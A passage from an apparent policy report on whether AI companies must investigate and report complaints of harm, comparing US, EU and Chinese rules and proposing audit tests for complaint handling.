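Companion-chatbot laws concentrate on suicide, though they seem closer to the accountant's case. California's Senate Bill 243, as enacted in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referring users to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must tell the state each year how many referrals they made, but they don't have to report individual injuries. The accountant never mentioned suicide, so even the yearly total might not include him.

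The law lets people sue if a violation injured them, so the couple might have a claim if the operator broke one of the law's rules. New York's law on AI companions also requires a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help, but it too has no system for reporting individual injuries.

### Whether anyone has to investigate

| Law or code | Must the developer report the accountant's case? | Must it investigate the complaint? |
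|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No, because the chatbot is not high-risk | Only after reporting a serious incident |
| EU code of practice | Yes, within 15 days, if it reasonably suspects a link | It must investigate serious incidents, but the code sets no test for complaints that might reveal one |
| California, SB 53 | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | No | No |
| California, SB 243 | No | No |

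The EU also requires companies to monitor high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models after release. Complaints would be an obvious source of information, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the rules don't specify how companies should analyse what they collect.

China comes closer to a general duty. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes an August 2023 regulation that requires AI services to give users a channel for reporting problems. Its Article 15 also requires companies to handle complaints promptly and inform people of the result. Companies must report "illegal content" to the government, but that duty depends on what a system produces, not on whether it injured anyone.

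US medical-device makers have to evaluate complaints before they know the cause, but the AI laws have no equivalent requirement. Because the duty to report under these laws begins with suspicion, companies have a reason to avoid investigating. A company that investigates the wife's email thoroughly may discover that it has to report the case, while one that never reads the transcript may never find out.

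### Should there be a general duty?

A general duty could require any company that offers an AI system to the public to investigate serious complaints of harm and, in some cases, report them individually to an authority. Supporters want the duty to promote both learning and accountability, but Wei and Heim warn that these goals are hard to combine. A company that expects a fine is less likely to volunteer what went wrong. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems, such as a confidential one for companies to share lessons and another that lets the public prompt an audit.

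Experience in other fields suggests that widespread reporting can work. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) receives reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Harm from a chatbot is harder to recognize, because a pilot can usually tell when a bird has hit the plane, while a family may take months to connect a delusion with a chatbot. Wei and Heim also cite a study of an emergency department in which healthcare staff identified the most new incidents, but reports from patients and families helped too. The accountant's situation is closer to this one, because only his wife knows both what the chatbot told him and what happened afterwards.

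*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* adds that reports can show whether existing regulators already have the authority to deal with a harm. A consumer-protection agency might be able to act on a pattern of false promises by a chatbot without a new AI law.

The main practical objection is the number of reports. In the invented triage example used earlier, a large company's classifier would flag 2,093 complaints a month, of which 95 would be severe. If an official spent two hours on each report, the severe ones would take 190 hours a month, a little more than one person's work. Reporting every flagged complaint would take 4,186 hours, or about 30 people, for one company. The FDA built up a backlog of almost 50,000 malfunction reports because they arrived faster than officials could read them.

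Companies also worry about liability, because a careful investigation produces documents that a plaintiff can use. A duty to investigate might therefore lead staff to write down as little as possible. According to act legal, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the firm doubts this will hold in practice. The US rule for hospitals gives firmer protection by keeping most of their device reports out of civil suits. If lawmakers copy it, they should protect only the report, not the underlying logs, or an injured person could lose the best evidence.

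Confidentiality can also keep important information from users. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and from 2027 it will publish only a yearly anonymised summary. Johnson (2025) points out that the public therefore won't learn which models were involved. Such a summary would not have helped the hospital at Yakima, which needed to know that the Hamilton injury involved the same machine.

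Cost matters most for small companies. A three-person firm can't keep a clinician on call, and complicated requirements might favour the largest developers. SB 53 avoids this by using thresholds for computing power and revenue, but those are poor measures of how many people a product can hurt. A small company's companion app, built on another developer's model, may have many vulnerable users. A threshold based on the number of users would be better, with simpler paperwork for companies below it.

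The case for requiring companies to investigate complaints is stronger than the case for requiring them to report every one. Companies would have to read every complaint of death or serious harm, preserve the evidence and record why they closed the case. They would report a case individually if they had reason to suspect that their system contributed to the harm, and give the authority only totals for the rest. The accountant's wife would then be sure of an investigation, whatever the company believed about its chatbot. Officials would still miss some cases that companies had wrongly closed, so auditors would have to look for those.

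### What an auditor should test

AI companies have little legal obligation to let outsiders examine how they handle complaints. An earlier version of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York dropped third-party audits too. The EU code expects an internal audit function and outside assurance "as appropriate". Until the law requires more, companies will usually be audited only if they volunteer or if an insurer or large customer demands it.

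An auditor will learn very little from the written procedure alone. AECL had a Hazards Committee, but nothing shows what it did about Yakima. An auditor would learn more from four tests.

The auditor sends invented complaints through every channel, including deployers, and checks whether each reaches someone who can act on it. Some should be vague, come from a relative or begin as a question. If the company handles all 60 of 60 such complaints properly, its failure rate for similar complaints is below about 5%, with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. If it mishandles six, the failure rate is likely between about 4% and 20%.

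Staff should know that the auditor plants complaints, but not which ones are planted. One senior person outside the complaints team has to know which they are, so that they can stop anyone from sending an ambulance to an invented address. Afterwards the company should mark the planted complaints as tests, or they will distort its search for patterns.

The auditor should measure how long each severe complaint waits before a person reads it, starting when the complaint arrives. An automatic reply doesn't count. The auditor should report the longest waits, because the median can hide them. If staff read 90 severe complaints within half an hour and five after ten days, the median is at most half an hour, even though five people in danger waited ten days. Unread complaints must count as still waiting, or a company could improve its figures by never opening them.

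The auditor should draw a random sample of closed severe complaints and give the evidence to two qualified people who haven't seen the original decision. Two are needed because even trained readers often disagree about delusions. If both think that six of 60 cases should have stayed open, a company with 300 closed cases has probably closed about 30 too early, though the true number could be from about 12 to 60. The auditor should also take a separate sample of cases closed for the reasons AECL gave, such as "impossible" or "no similar reports".

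A random sample can't reveal complaints that the company never recorded. The auditor can look for those by starting with lawsuits and news reports about the product, then checking whether the people involved had written to the company first and what it did in response. The same search at AECL would have tested whether news of the Georgia lawsuit had reached the engineers.

Investigators should be able, without the product team's consent, to read the relevant conversation, stop the deletion of logs, test the model, temporarily restrict a feature and notify an authority. The auditor should ask for a list of every time in the past year that investigators tried to do one of these things, including how long it took and who, if anyone, refused. If there were no refusals, investigators may have had real authority or may have stopped asking, and private interviews can help the auditor tell which.

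The EU code supports part of this. It bars the executive who oversees risk management from also being responsible for research or product development. It also lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as staff saying in anonymous surveys that they feel able to raise concerns.

Separating investigators from the product team may still not be enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that in June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada who had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, and some recommended telling the police. OpenAI's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold, and the company banned the account without telling anyone. In February 2026 the user killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

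That decision is hard to judge fairly in hindsight, because the article doesn't say how many other accounts looked similar and never led to violence. Reporting all of them could have sent police to the homes of many harmless people. It is also unknown whether the police could have prevented the shooting. But no Canadian law required a report, and OpenAI could apply its own standard without anyone outside the company checking it. OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for reporting and says it would refer the same conversations to the police today.

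Investigators will sometimes be wrong, so leaders have to be able to overrule them. A leader who does so should sign a written explanation, and the investigators should be able to take the disagreement to the board or an outside reviewer within a day or two. An auditor can later compare these explanations with what happened.

Employees who believe the company is ignoring a danger also need protection. SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and forbids retaliation. But these provisions cover only staff responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only concerns about catastrophic risk or violations of the act. A support agent who sees managers repeatedly close complaints like the one from the accountant's wife would have to rely on general whistleblower law. The auditor should therefore interview support staff, who read the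 complaints first, as well as the safety team.
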